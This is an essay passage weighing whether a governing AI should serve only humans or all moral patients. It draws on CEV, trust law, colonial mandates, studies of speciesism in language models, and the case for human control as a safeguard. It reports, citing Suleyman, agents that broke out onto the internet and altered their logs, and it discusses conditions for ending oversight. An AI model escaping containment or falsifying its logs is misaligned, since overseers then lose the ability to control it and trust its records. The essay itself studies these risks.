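If the AI left out babies or people in uncontacted tribes, their relatives might take offence. This is a good reason to include babies, but the relatives of people in an uncontacted tribe are mostly in the tribe themselves and don't know about the AI. The same reason would also support including dogs, because plenty of dog owners would be offended if the AI left their dogs out.

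The last reason is that including every living human keeps the boundary simple. This is the best of the four, because people could argue for years about whether a shrimp is sentient but rarely argue about whether someone is human. Moret objects that simplicity has no moral merit, since extrapolating one person's wishes would be simpler still. But everybody else wouldn't accept that, and Arbital's boundary is meant to be one that people could agree on. A better objection is that "all living vertebrates" is nearly as clear a boundary as "all living humans", so simplicity alone doesn't explain why the boundary should include only humans.

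*Contractualism and Animals*, by the philosopher Peter Carruthers, defends a similar boundary in much more detail. On his view, morality consists of the rules that rational agents would agree to live by. He assumes that animals aren't rational agents, so they have no rights of their own. Babies aren't rational agents either, but he thinks rational agents would give rights to every human for two reasons. The first is that unscrupulous people could easily abuse a rule that left some humans out, because no line separates a baby from an adult, or a slow adult from a severely disabled one, as sharply as humans are separated from other animals. The second is that people love their children too intensely to live by a rule that gave children no rights.

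Carruthers thinks that protecting babies only out of respect for their parents' feelings would treat a child like a cherished possession. If your Mercedes blocks the only way out of a mine where I would otherwise be stuck for five days, I may wreck the car, however much you love it. No parent could accept the same reasoning about a child.

These are sensible reasons for adults to protect babies, but they are odd reasons for a baby to have rights, because they all concern the safety and feelings of adults. Norcross, another philosopher, argues that social contract theories fail to solve the problem of marginal cases and beg the question against animals. Carruthers himself gives an example that is awkward for such theories. Astrid, an astronaut, has left the solar system for good with a cat and the Mona Lisa. She uses each in turn as a dartboard, and nobody will ever know. Carruthers is willing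 to say that she does nothing wrong to the painting, but he admits that what she does to the cat is surely wrong, and that the feelings of animal lovers back on Earth can't explain why.

He also doesn't think those feelings do much for farmed animals. Factory farming happens out of sight, so a farmer can tell anyone who objects, "If it upsets you, don't think about it." CEV is more promising here because it is based on what people would want if they knew what the AI knows, including what happens in the sheds.

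### Only the chief executive, or only men

Moret asks what we would think of an AI that extrapolated only the values of the chief executive of the company that built it, or only those of men. In the second case, women would count only as far as men, on reflection, cared about them. Perhaps men would turn out to care about women's interests as much as their own, but it would be wrong to bet women's future on that when we could include them directly. For the same reason, Moret thinks it is wrong to bet animals' future on humans caring about them.

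He argues that the bet on humans is worse. People tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and a chief executive has far more in common with other people than any of us has with a chicken. Humans also treat farmed animals badly. If men had treated women that badly, we would have even less confidence that men's reflection would protect women.

Moret also appeals to the principle from democratic theory that everyone whose interests a decision affects has a claim to have those interests represented. Real democracies don't follow this principle strictly. American elections affect people in Mexico, who can't vote in them. But Mexicans have their own government to represent them, whereas chickens under a governing AI would have nobody but the AI.

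Some defenders of CEV reply that these comparisons confuse caring about someone with needing to deal with them. On this view, each person would prefer the AI to follow only their own values, which already cover chickens if that person cares about them. People agree to include others' values because those others could otherwise stop them or try to build their own AI first. Men therefore have a reason to include women's values, because they need women's cooperation, but nobody has the same reason to include chickens' values.

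The same reasoning can explain why the deal should cover uncontacted tribes. If its members left out one group of powerless humans, anyone else with little influence might fear being next. Including all living humans reassures them and requires little of the members, because people in remote tribes probably don't want anything very alarming. Leaving out chickens doesn't create the same fear, because nobody in the coalition worries about being classified as one.

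This account plausibly describes how people might reach a deal, but it would also justify ignoring humans whose cooperation isn't needed. Under this account, a company that could finish its AI in secret would have no reason to consult anyone, and men would have no reason to consult women if women had no power. A defender can say that decent men would care about women anyway, but Moret thought that protection too risky.

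The need for cooperation doesn't clearly support equal shares, either. A reader commenting on Arbital's proposal points out that equal shares would drastically cut the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, which makes them a poor way to keep those people from fighting. If peace is the aim, people should get just enough influence to keep them cooperating, and the powerful would need more than the rest. Defenders answer that once anyone starts adjusting the shares, everyone will propose changes. Equal shares for living humans are a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without much discussion because it stands out.

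The humans-only boundary may stand out as a point of agreement only to people who already think in terms of human equality. Tomasik, in *CEV*, asks why the AI should leave out animals, dead humans or people who might have been born but weren't, and argues that whoever draws the line is already inserting their own values. He later became more sympathetic to CEV as a compromise, reasoning that cooperating means giving up part of what you want so that you don't end up with nothing. Moret also has practical doubts about his own proposal, because if powerful people strongly preferred a humans-only AI, pushing for an alternative could provoke a backlash that left animals worse off.

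So someone who cares about animals could have good reason to sign a humans-only agreement, but that wouldn't make the agreement fair to the animals. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each took a piece of Poland, partly to avoid a war among themselves. The peace was valuable, but it didn't give them a right to the land.

Digital minds could demand a place in the coalition if they became powerful enough before it made its deal. Including them would raise a new problem, because a mind that can copy itself a million times could claim a million shares. Moret would give new minds a say as soon as they exist, but let the beings already included decide which minds to create. Otherwise the AI could fill the world with minds that are very easy to please and then please them.

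### What language models have learned from people

A humans-only agreement would be less worrying if human values reliably protected animals. Language models offer some evidence about this because they learn from human writing. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to classify 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use, such as a remark by someone who loves a new pigskin jacket. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the statements and human reviewers checked them. The models classified each statement as speciesist or not and, separately, as morally wrong or not. On average, they classed 86% as speciesist but only 34% as wrong. The share classed as wrong was highest for statements about fur (49%) and lowest for statements about meat (28%), which roughly matches Western attitudes. Newer models weren't consistently more critical.

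Jotautaitė and colleagues also gave seven models a questionnaire scored up to 7, with higher scores meaning more speciesist attitudes. American adults had averaged about 3.6, and the models scored between 1.8 and 3.3. But when four models had to continue a sentence about killing, processing or eating an animal, they went along with it 59% of the time if the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, and refused 95% of the time if it was a cat, dog or dolphin. The models seem to have picked up the distinction people make between animals they love and animals they eat. The researchers call their results "weak evidence" against assuming that an AI aligned with human interests will also be aligned with animals' interests.

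The results are even weaker evidence about CEV, because the models learned from what people have written, not from what people would want after long reflection. A model trained only on books from 1700 would probably defend slavery, but that would be weak evidence of what the books' writers would have wanted after such reflection.

Models don't even reflect present attitudes faithfully, because companies train them further before release. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked three small models to rate how much of a mind various things have, from 0 to 10. The models rated animals 4.04 on average, while people rated them 6.25. When the researchers disabled the models' safety training, the models' rating rose to 5.59. Training that discourages chatbots from claiming to be conscious may therefore also lower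 their ratings of animals' minds.

A model's actions towards animals may also differ from what it writes about them. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) notes that tests of this kind measure text answers and don't show whether a model acts on them when it has tools such as a booking system.

People's behaviour doesn't settle what they would want on reflection. A reader of Tomasik's essay thought that people would care more about animals on reflection, since the public that buys factory-farmed meat also supports laws against cruelty, and the farms are out of sight. Tomasik replied that hundreds of organisations were working to preserve wild nature and practically none to reduce the suffering of wild animals.

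Reflection might also weaken every kind of partiality. Forethought gives the example of someone who buys their partner a birthday present even though they suspect that, after countless years of thought, they could no longer justify putting their partner first. Forethought expects that many people would find their idealised selves alien and ignore their advice. If humanity's extrapolated wishes were to close the chicken sheds, people who had agreed to CEV and still wanted their usual chicken might feel cheated, and by then they couldn't back out.

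## Trusteeship, and for whom the power is held

When a woman leaves money to two small grandchildren, she usually puts an adult in charge of it, such as their aunt. The aunt decides how to invest the money and when to spend it, but she must act for the children's good, not her own. Someone could defend a human-favouring AI in a similar way. Its makers would have enormous power, but they and the AI would hold it for humanity. The aunt needs no agent-relative permission to put the children first, and she doesn't need the neighbours to agree. If the makers of a governing AI are like her, their case doesn't depend on what parents may do for their own children or on a bargain among eight billion people.

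### The parts of a trust

A trust gives a trustee power over the interests of other people, the beneficiaries. The trustee owes them loyalty, which means using the power for their benefit. She may not make a private profit from it, even if they lose nothing by it. In an English case decided in 1726, a man held the lease of Romford Market in trust for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for a child, so the man took it for himself. The court made him hold it for the child anyway. If trustees could keep whatever their beneficiaries failed to get, they would have little reason to try hard to get it for them.

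The aunt must also be even-handed. She may spend more on a nephew who needs an operation than on his healthy sister, but not because she likes him better. She has to keep accounts and show them to the children or to whoever acts for them. If she gambles the money away, a court can order her to repay it and put someone else in charge.

So the aunt treats the children impartially among themselves but favours them over other people. She may not steal for them, but her partiality can go further than an ordinary person's. In 1950 some English trustees had agreed to sell a property, though not yet in a binding contract, when a higher offer came in. They felt honour-bound to refuse it, as a woman selling her own house could have done. A judge held that they couldn't simply refuse, because they had a duty to get the beneficiaries the best price.

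Calling a governing AI a trustee doesn't settle whether it may favour humans. A trustee has to be even-handed among its beneficiaries, whoever they are, and someone who says that they are all human is assuming the answer.

Whoever sets up a trust can choose its beneficiaries if the property is theirs to give. The grandmother doesn't have to leave anything to the boy next door, because the money is hers. If she had stolen it from the boy's family, her will wouldn't entitle her grandchildren to keep it. The makers of a governing AI would be handing it power over chickens and forests as well as over software they wrote. A defender who argues that they can name humans as the only beneficiaries, as the founder of a trust could, would have to show that power over all those other beings was humanity's to give away.

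### Rulers as trustees

In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke called a legislature's power "fiduciary", meaning that it is held in trust for others. In his account, people hand over power so that someone will protect their lives, liberty and property, and they may take it back if their rulers betray them. Locke says that "the people shall be judge" of whether that has happened. The people who set up the trust are its beneficiaries. Animals never handed over any power, and Locke thought that they were there for humans to use, so his account suits anyone who wants a trust for humans only.

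But most people never agreed to the government they live under. In *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), the legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent base the state's duties on its power over people rather than on their consent. They adapt Kant's idea that parents owe a child care because they brought it into the world without asking it. A state likewise has power over people who can't avoid it, and this is enough to make it their fiduciary. It may not dominate them or use them as mere instruments, and its duties cover foreigners on its territory as well as citizens.

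Criddle and Fox-Decent write about persons, so they don't count chickens among a state's beneficiaries. Yet a chicken under a governing AI would be at least as exposed to its power as any foreigner. A Kantian can answer that power creates a trust only when it is held over a person. This answer would include digital minds that could reason, but the example of parents as trustees makes it awkward to require reasoning, since a newborn can't reason either.

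Eyal Benvenisti, an Israeli scholar of international law, proposes a weaker duty to outsiders in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013). He compares a modern state to the owner of a flat in a crowded block, whose noise and leaks affect everybody else. He argues that a state may still put its own citizens first, but that it must listen to the foreigners its decisions affect and take their interests into account. It should also accommodate them, at least when its own people would lose nothing by it.

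The American environmental lawyer Edith Brown Weiss extended trusteeship to future generations. In her planetary trust, each generation may use the rivers and forests as a beneficiary, but as a trustee it must pass them on in no worse condition than it received them. People who will be born in 2300 can't vote, complain or sue. If they can still be beneficiaries, animals' inability to speak for themselves is a poor reason to leave animals out.

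### One valley under three trusts

Suppose a governing AI has to decide what to do with a wooded valley. A thousand people would like to live there. If the AI builds on the whole valley, each of them gets a house with a large garden and gains 10 units of welfare a year. If it builds only on the lower half, the houses stand closer together and each person gains 8. The deer, otters and birds lose their homes wherever it builds, and most of them live in the lower half's neighbouring woods, which the larger plan would clear. (Assume that these animals' lives are worth living, which may not be true of all wild animals.)

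| Plan | People gain | Animals lose | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build on the whole valley | 10,000 | 40,000 | −30,000 |
| Build on the lower half | 8,000 | 12,000 | −4,000 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A trustee that served only humans would build on the whole valley, because that plan gives humans the largest gain, 10,000 units. Its choice could change if it also looked after Brown Weiss's future generations. Suppose clearing all the woods would cause floods that harmed people downstream by 5,000 units a year once the present residents had died. The larger plan would then be worth only 5,000 a year to those later generations, and the smaller one 8,000. If the trustee therefore chose the smaller plan, some animals would keep their woods, but only because people needed the trees.

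A trustee for humans could also have enforceable duties to other beings, though how well these protect them depends on how strict the duties are. Benvenisti's duties would do little for the otters, because the smaller plan would leave each person 2 units worse off, so the AI could hear the case for the otters and still build on the whole valley. *Why current language models should align* (2026), from the advocacy group Animal Ethics, supports the stricter minimum that Tse, Moret and colleagues ask for, which rules out harm that an AI could prevent without significant sacrifice. If a loss of up to 3 units a person counts as insignificant, the AI must give up the large gardens. It needn't give up the houses, which are worth 8 units to each person, so it builds on the lower half.

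An AI acting as a trustee for all moral patients would leave the valley alone, since both building plans do more harm than good. But it wouldn't always side with the animals. Suppose the thousand people were homeless, and each would gain 60 units from the larger plan or 50 from the smaller one. The AI would then build on the lower half, for a net gain of 38,000.

An AI that multiplied human interests by a weight *w* could also reach any of these results. In the original example, it would leave the valley alone if *w* were below 1.5, build on the lower half if *w* were between 1.5 and 14, and build on all of it if *w* were higher. So a trustee with real duties to animals may act much like an AI that is mildly partial to humans. But a duty can still protect an animal when a very large number of people each want something small, whereas with a weight those small gains add up.

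In the choice about meat, closing the sheds would mean slightly worse dinners, a loss of 1 unit per person. That is below the limit of 3, so a trustee with the stricter duty would close the sheds, as would a trustee for all moral patients. A trustee for humans only would keep them open unless enough people minded.

### The "sacred trust of civilisation"

Rulers have often called themselves trustees, and the history isn't reassuring. After the First World War, the victors divided up Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire. Article 22 of the League of Nations' Covenant described the inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves", and their well-being as "a sacred trust of civilisation". On paper, each country that took charge of a territory was accountable for this trust, because it had to report annually to a commission in Geneva.

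The League of Nations mandate system had no effective way to remove a bad trustee. South Africa governed what is now Namibia under a mandate. In 1922 the Bondelswarts, a Nama people, resisted a steep tax on the dogs they used for hunting, and South African forces bombed them from the air. About a hundred people died. The League's commission in Geneva criticised South Africa but couldn't dismiss it. The United Nations General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, but South Africa stayed, and Namibia became independent only in 1990.

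This history gives people good reason to distrust anyone who claims to rule for others' benefit. The rulers judged whether their wards were ready to govern themselves, and they profited from judging them unready.

Some of this criticism doesn't apply to animals. The claim that Namibians weren't ready to govern themselves was false as well as insulting, but chickens really can't govern themselves, and refusing them a vote doesn't wrong them. In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams observes that oppressed people come of age when they start to speak for themselves and no longer depend on reformers from the group that oppresses them. "The other animals will never come of age," he adds, which is why humans will always act as their trustees.

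But the criticism of profiteering applies more strongly when the wards are animals, who can't speak and so can never expose a dishonest trustee. Someone who calls himself his chickens' trustee and then sells them for meat is using his power over them for his own gain, as the man with the Romford Market lease did. Williams uses "trustees" in passing and doesn't draw this conclusion. But if the word is more than a figure of speech, most of what people now do with farmed animals is a breach of trust.

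If digital minds that can feel and reason ever exist, they might one day no longer need a trustee. Their owners would then have the same motive the colonial powers had to keep finding that their wards weren't ready for self-government.

#### Humans as the wards

Humans could also become the wards. A governing AI would know far more than people do about medicine and economics, and it might decide, like Williams's managing visitors, that humans shouldn't run their own affairs. The objection to colonial rule would then apply in full, because people can speak for themselves. Locke thought that parents' power over a child ends when the child is old enough to reason, and he didn't require the child to reason as well as the parents. Similarly, an adult may refuse an operation even if she knows much less about surgery than her surgeon.

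In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to help people flourish, but they distinguish guidance that people have consented to from goals that someone else imposes on them. If a man asks an AI to stop him gambling, it is helping him with his own aim. If the AI decides by itself that he would be happier without poker, the aim isn't his, even if the AI is right. Laukkonen and colleagues also want many legitimate centres of oversight rather than one, which a governing AI would make very difficult.

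A trust for humans only might still treat humans badly. It would put their interests ahead of everyone else's, but the AI would decide what those interests were, unless people could overrule it or at least refuse its help.

### Who could remove a governing AI?

The aunt can lose her position because a court has authority over her and someone can go to that court on the children's behalf. Animals have usually had no one who could do this for them. In 1889 an English court upheld a dead man's gift of £750 a year for the upkeep of his horses and hounds, even though no one could sue on the animals' behalf if the trustees neglected them. American states have since let courts appoint a person to enforce a trust for a pet. So a trust can be enforceable even if its beneficiary can't speak, as long as someone else can go to court on the beneficiary's behalf.

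A governing AI would have no court above it unless its makers built one. Locke thought people could rise up against a ruler who betrayed them if no judge on earth could help. An uprising against an AI with no rival of equal power would probably fail, so before switching it on, its makers would have to arrange a way to remove it.

They would also have to decide who could order the AI's removal. If only the company that built the AI could remove it, the company could threaten removal to get what it wanted. If a majority of humans could, a trustee for all moral patients would be like an aunt whom only one of the two children can dismiss. She might try to be fair, but disappointing that child would be risky. Official advocates for animals could help, provided they could bring complaints to a body with the power to correct the AI. But the advocates would be humans, or AIs that humans had appointed,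 so animals would still depend on somebody's good faith.

Removal is also useless if nobody can tell when the trustee has broken its duties. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models follow the rules that their own developers publish. They generated 2,360 test prompts and had each developer's model judge whether its own answers complied, which made the test lenient. Anthropic's model complied about 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. These percentages are out of date, because newer models have long since replaced those tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

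One finding by Ahmed and colleagues matters whatever the model. OpenAI's rules told models to respond to dangerous situations with a disclaimer, basic precautions and only generic advice. The judges marked several models down for explaining how to do CPR, which could have saved a life. The researchers blame the wording of the rule. An auditor who checked a governing AI against a written list of duties could make the same mistake and pass an AI that followed the wording while its beneficiaries suffered.

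### Human control as a safeguard

Many people want humans to stay in control of powerful AI, including some who think human interests deserve no extra weight. They worry that an AI may not turn out as its makers intended. An AI meant to care about every moral patient might have learned to care about something else, and if nobody could stop it, animals could lose as much as people.

Suppose there is a chance *p* that such an AI has gone wrong, in which case it will do 10,000 billion units of damage this year to humans and animals together. Human overseers would catch nine out of ten such failures. But the overseers also like chicken, so they keep the sheds open for the year, at a net cost of 132 billion units. Their control does more good than harm if

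0.9 × *p* × 10,000 > 132

which means that *p* must be above about 1.5%. If *p* is 10%, control prevents an expected 900 billion units of damage and is well worth its cost. If *p* is 1%, it prevents only 90 billion and isn't. The sum counts everyone's interests equally, so someone can accept it without being partial to humans.

Nobody can measure *p* for a system that doesn't exist, but there is little reason to think it would be small. In November 2026 the directors of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the prime minister about the risks. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the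 institute also said there is no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems.

The argument supports less control than people may want. Most of the benefit comes from being able to stop an AI that has gone wrong, while all the harm in the example comes from overseers who use their power to protect their dinners. If they could halt the AI when it malfunctioned but couldn't order it to keep the sheds open, control would do almost no harm and would be worthwhile even at a very low *p*. But in practice, overseers who wanted to keep the sheds open could always claim that an AI trying to close them was malfunctioning.

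#### When the safeguard should end

If control is justified only as a safeguard, it should end when it does more harm than good. In the example, that would be when people had strong evidence that *p* was below 1.5%. The overseers would be poor judges of this, since they benefit from staying in charge. It would be better to settle the tests for ending control in advance and let an independent body apply them.

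The burden of proof should be on those who want to end control of a governing AI, because releasing it would give it power over everybody else's lives. No one has a right to that, however well prepared they are. Colonial trusteeship was different. In 1960 the UN General Assembly declared that a lack of preparedness should never be a pretext for delaying a people's independence, but the power that Namibians, for example, gained through independence was over their own lives. If the AI turned out to be a moral patient, it might have a strong claim not to be deleted or mistreated long before it had any claim to govern without supervision.

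People also needn't hand everything over at once. They could let the AI make final decisions about bus timetables before it made any about woodland, since a bad timetable is easy to replace and a wood may take centuries to grow back. The power to switch the AI off should be the last they give up, if they give it up at all, because they couldn't reverse that decision if it proved to be a mistake.

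### Where developers and governments stand

No leading developer or government has published a plan for the kind of governing AI discussed here, but several have said whom AI should serve and who should control it.

Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that Microsoft released a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026 and intends it to guide its models from 2027. Revell says the draft aims for humans to keep meaningful control over the development of superintelligence. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

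The code starts from the premise that "people matter more than AI", in a passage that the blogger Reece (2026) quotes with approval. If AIs have no feelings, putting people before them is no more partial than putting people before cars. If some future AIs do have feelings, the premise gives humans extra weight and needs a defence. The premise has no bearing on how people compare with animals such as chickens.

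Microsoft also doesn't want to build anything like a governing AI. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes very capable systems that always work in the service of people, tend to specialise in particular problems and operate within limits. Such systems would hold narrow powers in trust for humans, so they would do much less harm than a governing AI to anyone the trust leaves out.

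Other humanists have defined their aims more broadly. According to Humanists UK's *Humanists pass global declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025), the declaration's supporters hold that AI's ultimate value lies in its contribution to human happiness. They add that decisions about AI should reflect responsibilities to future generations, to ecosystems and to "the wider animal kingdom". This is close to a trust for humans with duties to others that nobody could enforce.

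#### Suleyman and Anthropic

Suleyman also opposes giving weight to the welfare of AI systems. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he states flatly that AIs are not conscious and don't suffer. He mainly criticises the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. Anthropic writes there that it is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient". Suleyman thinks that a model trained on such statements will come to expect freedoms and rights, and that people may then be unable to control it.

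He supports this with an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, told to get the highest score they could on a benchmark, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, broke out onto the internet and altered their logs. He asks readers to imagine that the agents had also believed they were unjustly imprisoned. That is a worrying thought, but by his own account they escaped without any such belief, so avoiding talk of welfare would not be enough to keep agents under control. Researchers could test how much worse that talk would make things.

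Suleyman makes a stronger point about evidence. If Anthropic trains Claude to express uncertainty about its moral status, then its doing so is no evidence of whether it has any. But the same is true of denials from a model trained to deny having feelings. Evidence about AI welfare would have to come from something other than models' self-reports.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) notes that Suleyman's objection is to how Anthropic trains Claude, and isn't a finding about Claude's experience. If a future model could suffer, it might still be dangerous to teach it to demand its rights, and people might be justified in keeping control of it for everyone's safety. But they would owe it decent treatment, just as a guardian has duties to a child who doesn't know she has any rights. Suleyman's argument about control is a reason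 for developers to be careful about what they teach a model, but not to ignore any interests it may have.

Anthropic's position is closest to a trust with duties to others. Animal Ethics notes that the constitution refers explicitly to the "welfare of animals and all sentient beings", and considers this a limited but real step. The phrase leaves open how much that welfare should count, so it is compatible with anything from a mild duty to full impartiality. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight during the current period of AI development. Human control here is a safeguard, and limiting the request to the current period implies that control might one day be relaxed.

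#### The Manchester Compact

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, calls on nations to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is "a force for good, not harm".

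The middle two guardrails resemble a trustee's duty to account, and the power to step in resembles the power to remove a trustee. Burnham wants elected governments that serve the public to shape AI's future, so the beneficiary is presumably the public. He doesn't mention animals or digital minds.

His "always" goes further than the safeguard argument, which would let control end once it was no longer needed. He could defend it by saying that people have a right to govern themselves, however trustworthy an AI becomes. That is a good reason for people never to give up control over their own lives, but it doesn't entitle them to keep the chickens in the sheds. Governments could agree to keep the power to stop an AI but not to use that power to protect cruelty to animals. Burnham's guardrails don't rule out such an agreement, since they don't specify who must be safe from harm.
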